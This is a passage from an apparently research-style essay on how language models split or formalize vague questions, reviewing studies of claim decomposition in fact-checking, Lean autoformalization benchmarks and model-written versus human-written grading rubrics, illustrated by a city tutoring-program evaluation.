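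Several measures help most when they fail in different ways, but the assistant's original three can all improve even when tutoring adds nothing. The finding about strategy selection suggests another precaution, having the chief state what the program is for before seeing any measures. This extrapolates from an experiment about managers choosing a firm's strategy.

### When breaking a question down helps

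People sometimes make better estimates by splitting a question into parts. In *Judgmental decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 participants make 1,078 estimates on ten problems, some directly and some by estimating several quantities and multiplying them. Decomposition improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very uncertain about. On other problems, it often made estimates worse.

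A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the chief wants to know how many hours of private tutoring the city's children receive in a year. This equals the number of children, times the share with a private tutor, times the average hours for each. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, their sizes on a logarithmic scale combine as

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

If three parts are each typically off by a factor of 2, their product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 10, but worse than one that is off by a factor of 2. If all three parts are too high by a factor of 2, the errors don't cancel and the product is eight times too high.

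Decomposition can also help with judgments that have no formula. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes designing an interview for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old impressions had. Interviewers also formed an overall impression after scoring the traits, and it predicted performance just as well as the sum, so people may be able to keep the holistic judgment if they score the parts first.

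In both cases, people could check whether the parts answered the original question. Multiplying the three tutoring estimates gives the quantity the chief asked for, and the army could compare interview scores with how the soldiers later performed. No formula combines sub-questions into an answer to "Is it working?", and the chief can't later look up the true answer to see whether the sub-questions were well chosen.

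### Tests on language models

Few researchers have tested language models for these effects directly. The closest evidence on substitution comes from *The Riddle Riddle*, in which Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the answer is that three days have passed.

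| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The better the models had memorized a riddle, the more likely they were to get its altered version wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) and *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) report similar failures on altered logic puzzles.

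This resembles attribute substitution, since a related answer comes up easily and nothing stops it. But the models answered a remembered puzzle, whereas Kahneman's participants judged an easier property. Fascendini and colleagues also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, which might have caught the switch. AI research assistants often use such reasoning, so they may do better. An assistant that has read many program evaluations could still answer the usual evaluation question instead of the chief's, and nobody has shown how often that happens.

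Results on famous tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on a problem similar to the Linda problem. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original version but incorrectly in all 500 trials of an edited one. Imannezhad and colleagues avoided the famous wording by giving GPT-5 the election questions that people had answered. The model rated a combination too high in 18.8% of judgments, about a third of the human rate.

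Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two predictions of support theory on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, which resembles the human pattern. The probabilities from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, read from its first output token, added up to only 0.71. Neither model showed the unpacking effect, since both gave "X or Y" a slightly lower probability than "not Z", which means the same thing here. The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for four exhaustive election outcomes differed from 1 by only about 0.001, while the sum of people's probabilities differed by 1.25.

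Models therefore don't share one human-like bias, but asking them related questions separately can still make their answers inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping ranges of a stock's next-day return, one range at a time. In one especially inconsistent case, the probabilities for two adjacent ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but the probability for the combined range was 0.8167. When Andrews and Sarkar asked one model, GPT-OSS-120B, all 14 questions in a single query, the inconsistency almost vanished. This result counts against the strict separation of workers in factored cognition. Asking the questions together doesn't help with omissions, though, since a model can give consistent probabilities for a list of outcomes that leaves out the important one.

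Researchers don't appear to have repeated the fault-tree experiment with language models. The nearest tests replace the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with "None of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that this lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 90.8% to 65.7%. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that when the correct label was missing and the remaining options were plausible, eight models chose a wrong option in 31.8% to 60.2% of cases. Nearly all of them detected that the label was missing more often when the remaining options were implausible. Video models in *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) gave "None of the above" almost no probability and were about as confident as when the correct answer was available.

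These models had to spot one missing answer on someone else's list, whereas an assistant has to notice gaps in a list it wrote itself, with no "None of the above" option to remind it. The agricultural result suggests that gaps might be harder to notice when the sub-questions look sensible than when they are poor.

Decomposition also seems to help models when the parts have a known formula. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that a short arithmetic breakdown brought errors on probability problems close to the minimum, but asking models for several weighted estimates increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

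The findings about people still apply to the person reading the report, however the models behave. If the fault-tree results carry over, a chief who sees three favorable checks will underrate everything the assistant didn't check. A general warning that "other factors may matter" will do little to correct this, much as the branch for "all other problems" did little in the fault trees. The assistant could instead name the largest omissions, for example "I did not check whether pupils missed science lessons." Support theory predicts that the chief will then give that possibility more weight, perhaps too much, so the assistant should also say how likely it is and what it would take to find out.

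## Experiments on models that split or formalize statements

An assistant's sub-questions are hard to compare with the chief's question because nobody has written down exactly what the chief meant. Two other uses of language models start from a complete written statement, so researchers can more easily compare it with the model's output. Fact-checking systems split a claim into smaller claims and check each one separately. Autoformalization systems translate ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check.

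### When the parts are true and the whole is not

In a typical fact-checking system, one model splits each sentence of a text into short claims, a search finds evidence on each claim, and a second model labels each claim "supported" or "not supported". The system usually accepts a sentence only if all its claims are supported. Researchers often call these short claims "atomic claims" because each should state a single fact.

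Splitting a sentence into separate claims can expose a mistake. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a model summarized an interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence makes four claims, two about what airlines argue and two about what experts dispute. In the interview, the expert accepted the excuse about weather and rejected only the one about labor. The claim that experts dispute the weather excuse is therefore unsupported, which someone judging the whole sentence could easily miss.

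But splitting can also hide a mistake. Suppose the assistant writes, "Reading scores rose because pupils had tutors." A system might split this into "reading scores rose" and "pupils had tutors". School records confirm both, so the system accepts the sentence without checking whether tutoring caused the rise, which is the claim that matters most to the chief. To prevent such losses, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) has a model list the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before splitting it.

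Splitting a claim can lose meaning that the claim implies but doesn't state. In *QUANTEMP*, V, Anand and colleagues (2024) collected 15,514 real claims about numbers and dates that professional fact-checkers had rated. One was that American families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. A system could split this into "some households earning up to about $86,000 would pay more" and "their average increase would be $794", and the evidence supports both. But the increase affected only 8 million households, about 6.5% of those in the bottom three-fifths by income. The original claim implied that the increase was typical, and fact-checkers rated it "false".

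Another claim was that the immigration agency ICE spends four times as much to detain a person for a year as a public school spends on a student. V and colleagues point out that this implies very long detentions, which are unusual. A good list of sub-questions would therefore include how long people stay in detention, even though the claim doesn't mention it.

### Mixed results from splitting

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether splitting claims makes fact-checking more accurate. *MiniCheck* tested eight systems that already had the documents they needed. Splitting each claim raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%, changed the other systems' accuracy by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, and required two to four times as many checks. These models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it separates checking a claim from finding evidence about it. The paper says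 splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence.

The results from V and colleagues fit that explanation, since their systems had to search. The team reports macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights each possible verdict equally. Searching with the original claim scored 52.5, and searching with yes-or-no sub-questions scored 57.1, even though each method used three pieces of evidence per claim. On claims that compare quantities, the score rose from 40.7 to 53.6. A second way of splitting claims scored only 53.4 overall. Reviewers who checked a sample of 20 claims rated its questions slightly more complete but less useful, so covering every part of a claim's wording doesn't guarantee good evidence.

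In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue that each part of a split claim needs its own evidence. They split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. People labeled each one true, false or unverified and marked the passages that justified the label. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, judged the original rumors under several conditions.

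| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 56.4 |
| Parts with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each part | 58.7 |
| Parts with human labels, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |

Most of the benefit of splitting a claim depended on work that people had already done. Matching evidence to each part produced a clear gain only when the model also received the correct human labels for the parts. Without those labels, the model did worse than when it judged the whole claim. When it used its own labels instead, it scored 59.6 with matched evidence and 43.4 with repeated evidence. Two other datasets had neither labels nor matched evidence for the parts. Splitting made no clear difference on one and lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8 on the other.

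The kind of mistake mattered too. A second labeling system was less accurate than Qwen3-14B but answered "unverified" about twice as often, and with matched evidence its labels led to almost the same final score, 58.4. Akhter and colleagues conclude that marking a part as uncertain does less damage than giving it a confident wrong label. If an assistant can't find a comparison group, it should tell the chief instead of guessing how similar pupils did.

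### Small enough to check, complete enough to understand

Splitting a claim into smaller ones usually makes it easier to check but also removes context, and there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits into one claim about each state, but a system could keep splitting until it produced "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists", which are true but unhelpful.

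Magomere and colleagues found that methods producing very many or very few claims per input did poorly. One method averaged 22.9 claims and scored 65.5 on macro-F1, while another averaged 1.7 and scored 65.9. The model they trained averaged 8.1 claims and scored 71.8, and a standard prompt without special training averaged 8.3 and scored 69.8. The methods also differed in their instructions, models and training, so the number of claims can't explain the whole difference.

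Rigid ways of splitting claims can reduce accuracy especially sharply. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested a system that divided each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, then looked for evidence on each item separately. In ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, the system was less accurate than asking for a verdict on the whole claim. The largest drop was 27.6 percentage points, from 88.7% to 61.1%.

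One of the errors they describe is "patchwork aggregation", in which different documents support different parts of a claim but don't describe the same event. Suppose the claim is that tutoring raised third-graders' reading scores. One document reports that tutoring raised fifth-graders' reading scores, and another reports that third-graders enrolled in the tutoring program. Together the documents mention every part of the claim, but neither reports that third-graders' scores rose.

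Dey and Collomosse recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across the ten combinations by adding a step. After gathering evidence for the parts, the model reassessed it against the full claim. This step can't recover a passage the model failed to select earlier. It also doesn't help when a passage supports the claim on its own but the surrounding text undermines it, as in the tax example.

Splitting still gave readers better reason to believe "supported" verdicts, because more of them cited evidence that established the claim. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time when asked directly, but an automatic check found that only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited such evidence. Splitting raised that share to 72.5% but lowered accuracy to 51.4%. With the extra step, the share was 68.1% and accuracy was 53.8%.

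A claim that has lost its context can also receive the right verdict for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence that calls Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, the architect of an immigration policy. A system extracts the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" and confirms it using a page about a building architect named John Miller. The original sentence and the extracted claim are both true, so comparing only their verdicts wouldn't reveal the mix-up.

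Their system, Claimify, resolves ambiguities before it splits a sentence. Suppose a sentence says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies. This could mean that each company made progress in both fields or that each made progress in only one. If the context says that one company builds solar panels and the other helps farms save water, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify uses it. When no reading is clearly right, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including the unambiguous parts.

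Claimify also puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." An assistant could do the same with the chief's question, so that the chief could see which words it had added: "Is the new tutoring program working [for all enrolled pupils, compared with no tutoring]?"

In a test on long AI-written answers, 99.0% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the source sentence and its context, as did 99.2% of those extracted by a competing method, VeriScore. But VeriScore's claims covered only 56.1% of the checkable information, compared with 87.6% for Claimify. Almost all of a method's extracted claims can therefore follow from the source even when they omit nearly half of the checkable information.

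This coverage measure deliberately ignores anything that can't be verified. If a sentence describes the "iconic" American flag and its 50 stars, a good set of claims includes the stars and leaves out "iconic". That makes sense for fact-checking, but it would be risky for the chief's question, where the parts that are hardest to verify may matter most.

### Formal statements that mean something else

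Autoformalization translates ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language such as Lean. A formal statement compiles if Lean's software accepts it as well formed. When a system also supplies a proof, the software can check that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement means what the mathematician wrote, because its input doesn't include the original.

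A system asked to formalize the theorem "Every whole number divisible by 6 is divisible by both 2 and 3" in Lean might instead formalize "Every whole number divisible by 6 is divisible by 2" and give a valid proof. The Lean statement compiles and is true, but it leaves out divisibility by 3.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, developed a test for this. For each problem, they prepare a reference statement T and a set of smaller theorems, called shadows, that together are equivalent to it. In the example, the shadows are:

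- S₁: every number divisible by 6 is divisible by 2.
- S₂: every number divisible by 6 is divisible by 3.

A generated statement G passes if it compiles with its proof and meets three conditions:

G ⇒ S₁, G ⇒ S₂, and (S₁ and S₂) ⇒ G

The first two conditions catch omissions, and the third catches additions.

| Generated statement | Implies S₁ | Implies S₂ | Follows from S₁ and S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
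| Divisible by 6 means divisible by 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divisible by 6 means divisible by 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Divisible by 12 means divisible by 2 and 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Divisible by 6 means divisible by 2 and 3, and divisible by 10 means divisible by 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

(In formal logic, any two true theorems imply each other. The benchmark therefore uses prepared proofs that try to derive one statement from the other.)

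In the third row, a small change leaves the conclusion intact but narrows the theorem to multiples of 12. Similarly, an assistant might keep the chief's wording about reading gains but count only regular attenders.

The test agreed with experts 98.8% of the time on whether a generated statement was correct. Treating every statement that compiled as correct agreed with them only 17.8% of the time. Preparing the shadows and their proofs took about ten minutes per problem, because a language model drafted them and Lean checked that each set was complete. But experts still had to check that the reference statement matched the original theorem, and they sometimes miss errors. Han and colleagues withdrew one problem after finding a mistake in its reference statement.

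### How often the meaning survives

The ShadowBench test set contains 178 theorems from postgraduate and research-level mathematics. The best system tested was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced. It had to write both a formal statement and a proof. Its output compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed the full test on only 11.2%, fewer than one in five of those that compiled.

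*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap on material from 103 graduate textbooks. The systems wrote formal statements and definitions but no proofs, and a judge model decided whether each was faithful to the original. All the systems used open-weight models, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models available.

| Benchmark and system | Compiled | Compiled and judged correct |
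|---|---|---|
| MathAtlas definitions, gpt-oss-120b | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| MathAtlas statements, ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| MathAtlas statements, Kimina 7B | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| ShadowBench, Claude Opus 4.8 agent | 61.8% | 11.2% |

Kimina 7B had the highest compile rate for MathAtlas statements but one of the lowest rates of correct translation, so choosing a system by compile rate would have meant picking one of the worst at preserving meaning. The exact rates of correct translation are uncertain because, in a separate test, the judge model's labels matched human labels only 75% of the time on statements and 80% on definitions.

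Advanced mathematics is difficult partly because its terms depend on long chains of earlier definitions. In MathAtlas, these chains are 30 levels deep on average. On about 700 items with the deepest chains, the best system was correct only 2.6% of the time. Workers in factored cognition had a similar but smaller problem when they received a phrase such as "target pupils" without its definition.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra textbook that defines F early on as either the real or the complex numbers. A formal version of a later exercise used only the complex numbers. It looked reasonable beside the exercise, which doesn't repeat the definition, and an expert-curated benchmark included it as a correct answer. Other experts later found the mistake. Any theorem that relied on this version would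 also lack the real case.

### Finding every difference

Feng and colleagues used such cases to test whether models can find differences in meaning themselves. Their benchmark, FaithAlign, contains 460 pairs of informal and formal statements with the context needed to interpret them. Experts linked each phrase to its counterpart and marked whether the two meant the same. Models had to do the same task, which included noticing phrases with no counterpart.

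OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects. When the researchers inferred an overall verdict from its links, its balanced accuracy was 93.1%, so it usually noticed when something was wrong. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective pairs, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It found just one defect in 68% of the pairs that had exactly two. If an assistant fixed only the problems such a check reported, the result could easily still be wrong.

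These scores partly reflect a demanding task. A defect counted as found only if the model's link overlapped with the experts' link, and the experts didn't always draw the same links. After a second expert reviewed each item, the final links overlapped with the first expert's by 81.9%. But most of the defects the models missed were in phrases they hadn't linked at all, which suggests that the models had more trouble finding defects than judging them.

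A second experiment is more relevant to vague questions. The researchers removed the informal context from 146 pairs. In 85 of them, the formal statement was then faithful under one reasonable interpretation and unfaithful under another, so the right answer was that its faithfulness could not be determined. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of these 85 cases and gave a definite verdict on the rest.

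When the researchers supplied context that fixed one reading or the other, the model judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. Its main weakness was failing to detect that the verdict depended on missing information. Earlier research on ambiguous questions found a similar gap between what models can recognize and what they do unprompted. These findings are a reason for the assistant to write out several readings of "working" before it answers.

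### Translating back

When there is no reference statement, researchers can try round-trip checking. A model first splits or translates the original statement. A second step then reconstructs the statement from the result and compares the reconstruction with the original. If the reconstruction is missing something, the first step may have lost it.

*Hi-Q* uses a form of this check on questions that require several linked facts. The system first searches for an answer to the whole question and splits it only if the evidence is insufficient. A model then checks whether answering the two parts in order would recover the intent of the question they came from, without adding, omitting or reordering anything. If not, the model can try once to repair the split, and the system discards the split if the repair fails.

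The check led to repairs in 14.8% to 18.8% of splits, depending on the dataset, but had little effect on the final answers. On one dataset, removing it lowered the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 57.2 to 56.5. For questions that needed four linked facts, the score fell from 39.2 to 38.2. In a separate test on 300 questions, a version that split every question got 57.3% exactly right, compared with 60.7% for the version that split only when necessary. Avoiding unnecessary splits may therefore matter more than repairing bad ones.

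Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *KELPS*, observed that translating formal mathematics back into ordinary language loses meaning and adds measurement errors, although they gave no figures. They instead had a model rate how well each formal statement matched the original, three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. A statement passed only if it received the top score at least twice.

Checking a formal statement by back-translation can produce errors in either direction. A poor back-translation can make a faithful formal statement look wrong. The model doing the back-translation might also recognize a familiar theorem and write out its usual version, restoring a condition that the formal statement left out. The comparison would then miss the omission.

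This second error is especially likely with a vague question. A model given only the assistant's three questions about attendance, scores and parents' satisfaction, and told to reconstruct the chief's original question, might well produce "Is the tutoring program working?" That matches the chief's wording, but the sub-questions still lack a comparison with similar pupils. A more useful reconstruction would cover exactly what the three answers establish, as in "Did attendance and scores rise, and are parents satisfied?" The chief could then see at once that the question had changed.

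### Why mathematics is the easy case

A mathematical statement usually has one meaning once the reader knows its definitions and conventions. Experts can write that meaning down, and software can then help test whether a translation matches it. If two experts disagree about a formal statement, they can often settle this by finding a missing assumption or an earlier definition in the textbook.

The low success rates in these experiments don't carry over directly to research assistants, because writing advanced mathematics in Lean is difficult in itself, and an assistant asking about tutoring doesn't need a formal proof. But the mathematical tests depend on a reference statement for judging the translation, and the assistant has none. The chief's question may have several acceptable precise versions, and the chief may not yet have chosen among them.

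Fact-checking lies between the two. The claim is already written, but people can disagree about what it implies, as with the claim about detention costs. A system may then have to decide how a typical reader would understand the claim before choosing which parts to check.

The assistant can partly replace a reference statement by asking the chief to approve one precise version of the question, such as "Did enrolled pupils gain at least three points more in reading than similar pupils?" The tests for missing and idle sub-questions can then use that version, though they can't reveal anything the chief forgot to include in it.

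## Comparing model-written and human-written checklists

Most open-ended requests have no reference statement like the one experts can write for a theorem, but people can list what a good answer would have to do. Researchers can compare this list with one a model writes from the same request to see what the model left out, added or misread. This is the most direct test of whether a vague request keeps its meaning when a model makes it checkable, although the people who write the human lists rarely made the requests themselves.

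### How rubrics work

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to education, where teachers use them to make their standards explicit. Some rubrics score several broad qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, on a scale. Others contain only yes-or-no criteria, which a judge model can check one at a time.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use a common scoring formula for the yes-or-no kind:

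score(y) = Σ wₖ v(cₖ, y) / Σ wₖ

Here v(cₖ, y) is 1 if answer y meets criterion cₖ and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. They give critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. (Some rubrics also deduct points for mistakes.) An invented rubric for reports on the tutoring program might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
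| Compares enrolled pupils with similar pupils who had no tutor | 5 | No | Yes |
| Gives the change in enrolled pupils' reading scores | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the cost per pupil | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 4/9 = 44% | 8/9 = 89% |

If the first criterion is missing, Report A scores 100% and Report B scores 75%, so one omission reverses the ranking. A criterion can also be too loose. For example, "Compares enrolled pupils with other pupils" would be met by a comparison with the best school in the city. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of both problems: a factual error that no criterion covers, and a wrong answer that passes because a criterion is underspecified.

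Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that each criterion test one thing, state clearly what counts as a pass, and make sense by itself. In their system, the judge model receives the answer and a single criterion, but never the original request. Anything the person making the request meant but the criteria omit therefore can't affect the score.

A rubric is used to grade an answer and an assistant's sub-questions are used to search for one, but writing either requires reading the request, deciding what matters and putting it in a checkable form.

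### The RubricBench experiment

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) compared model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of AI-written answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, and people had already recorded which was better. The requests came from existing collections and covered general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety.

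Human annotators wrote between 2 and 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request, usually 4 to 6, without seeing the two answers. They included requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria both had agreed on.

Judge models then chose the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

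| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from replacing own rubric with human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
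| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

Every model gained between 22 and 28 points from the human rubric, and the stronger models gained almost as much as the weakest one. They could apply good criteria when given them but seldom wrote good criteria themselves.

One might suspect that the judge models were simply bad at using their own rubrics. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by a Gemini model, so the weakness lay mainly in the rubrics. (Nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the Gemini rubrics misled people or just failed to help them.)

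Judge models also made mistakes with good criteria. In one case, the human rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge detected that neither answer named one, then picked the answer that met four of the five criteria, as if the missing quarterback were a minor fault. An assistant that counts favorable sub-answers about tutoring can make the same mistake.

### How much of the human list models recover

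Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists directly. Suppose people wrote M criteria for a request and a model wrote K. If at least one of the model's criteria matches H of the human ones, and U of the model's criteria match no human criterion, then

coverage = H / M

unmatched share = U / K

"Rubric recall" is the share of the annotators' criteria that the model's list matches, and the "hallucination rate" is the share of the model's criteria that match none of the annotators'. If the annotators list four criteria for a report on tutoring, and a model lists six, two of which match, rubric recall is 2/4, or 50%, and the hallucination rate is 4/6, or 67%.

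Under their strict definition, two criteria match only if they check the same thing and would accept or reject essentially the same answers. A model did the matching, and it agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

| Method for writing rubrics | Average number of criteria | Coverage | Unmatched share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
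| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Even the best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of the human criteria, though it wrote about three times as many criteria as a typical annotator. It may have done best because it starts from broad criteria that people selected.

Having the models write more rubrics didn't improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini combined 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics changed accuracy by a point or less. Human criteria helped much more. Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two human criteria chosen at random, far above its score with a full rubric of its own, and 85.3% of the time with eight. The extra model-written criteria apparently repeated what earlier ones covered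 and left the same gaps.

### Two requests the models misread

One user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The request gives no interest rate, and the user might mean a deposit or a loan. A deposit with interest added once a year would grow to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%.

The criteria in the human-written rubric are noticing the missing information, avoiding a calculation based on guesses and requesting the rate. The model-written rubric measures whether the arithmetic is correct under the answer's assumptions. One answer contained a request for the rate, and the other used an assumed rate of 3% to calculate a result. The second scored higher on the model-written rubric because the first contained no number to check.

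Another user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format and "to handle all the cases". No program can realistically do this. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this, say which queries it supports and provide code for those. The model's rubric requires the code to handle all the cases and to use a particular software library and coding pattern that the user never mentioned. It therefore rejected an honest answer that covered some queries and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover them all.

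In both cases, the model turned the literal wording into a list of things to produce, without checking whether anyone could produce them. This problem was especially serious on safety requests. When someone asked for inappropriate content about a real celebrity, the model's rubric listed details the answer had to include, whereas the human rubric required a refusal. Across all safety requests, the better methods were right only about 25% to 40% of the time with model-written rubrics, but around 90% with human ones.

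A rubric for the chief could fail the same way. If it requires "the number of points by which tutoring raised reading scores", a report that makes up a number will score higher than one that explains why nobody can know the number without a comparison group.

### How much of the gap is lost meaning

The way the experiment selected its pairs makes the gap look larger than it would be for ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the request was complex, the worse answer looked better on the surface, or judge models made several kinds of reasoning error about it, so models were likely to do badly. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three more conventional benchmarks, where it averaged 87.0% without any rubric, so a human rubric couldn't have added 28 points there.

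The annotators also didn't make the requests themselves. Someone asking about savings might prefer a worked example at a clearly labeled 3% rate, or a small table of results at several rates. The human rubric would penalize either, because it rules out calculations based on guessed figures. RubricBench therefore measures whether a model agrees with careful outsiders about what the asker wanted. These outsiders may also judge answers similarly to the people who recorded the preferences, which would raise the human rubrics' accuracy.

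An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong. It may be a broader or narrower version of a human criterion, or a reasonable concern that the annotators overlooked. When Zhang and colleagues had a Claude model rate how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. That difference is much smaller than the unmatched share of 54% to 76% suggests, so "hallucination rate" is a misleading name for that share.

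Matching scores also depend heavily on how a match is defined. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) found that a combined measure of coverage and precision fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) found a similar drop on finance questions. Five simpler methods covered 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria when a matching criterion only had to make the same demand, but 13% to 46% when it also had to give the same expected value, such as the correct debt ratio. Much of that shortfall came from facts the models hadn't looked up rather than concerns they had missed.

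Experts don't agree perfectly with one another either. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians write separate rubrics for each of 823 medical cases, then used the rubrics to rank AI-written clinical notes. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In later versions of the experiment, two clinicians' rubrics agreed at 0.38 to 0.43, while a clinician's and a model's agreed at 0.42 to 0.46. These figures are partly explained by improvements in the notes, most of which now scored near the top, leaving little to rank. In earlier versions, with more varied notes, clinicians agreed with each other more than with the model. RubricBench doesn't measure agreement between humans, because it compares models with a single reconciled human list.

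Evidence is mixed on whether a poor rubric is better than none. All seven models in the RubricBench table did better with their own rubrics than without, by 1.6 to 19.0 points. But when Sun and colleagues tested five judge models on the same pairs, average accuracy was 57.3% with self-written rubrics and 57.4% without. Rubrics helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash by about eight points and hurt Qwen3.5-397B by about six. On more conventional benchmarks, rubrics lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average from 87.0% to 78.5%, which means it misjudged some pairs that it had judged correctly without them.

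These objections limit what we can conclude from the size of the gap, but they don't account for the gap itself. The judges, requests and answers stayed the same and only the rubrics changed, and people who used the models' rubrics had the same trouble as the models did.

### What narrows the gap

Showing a model examples of human rubrics helps somewhat. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had the small model Qwen3-14B write criteria for health questions and compared them with criteria written by physicians. They then showed the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. The share of physicians' criteria that it missed fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the share of its own criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. However, its lists became more repetitive.

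One question came from a woman in labor at a small rural health post without a surgery unit, who asked what to do if there were complications. Given no examples, the model wrote a checklist that called for warning signs and a prompt transfer. The physicians' checklist also called for telling her to work with the post's staff, who could help stabilize her while she waited for transport, and it penalized advice to perform maneuvers that someone in labor can't do on her own. However, the physicians' checklist awards 7 points for mentioning that light pressure may help a prolonged labor and deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, so the same advice could both gain and lose points.

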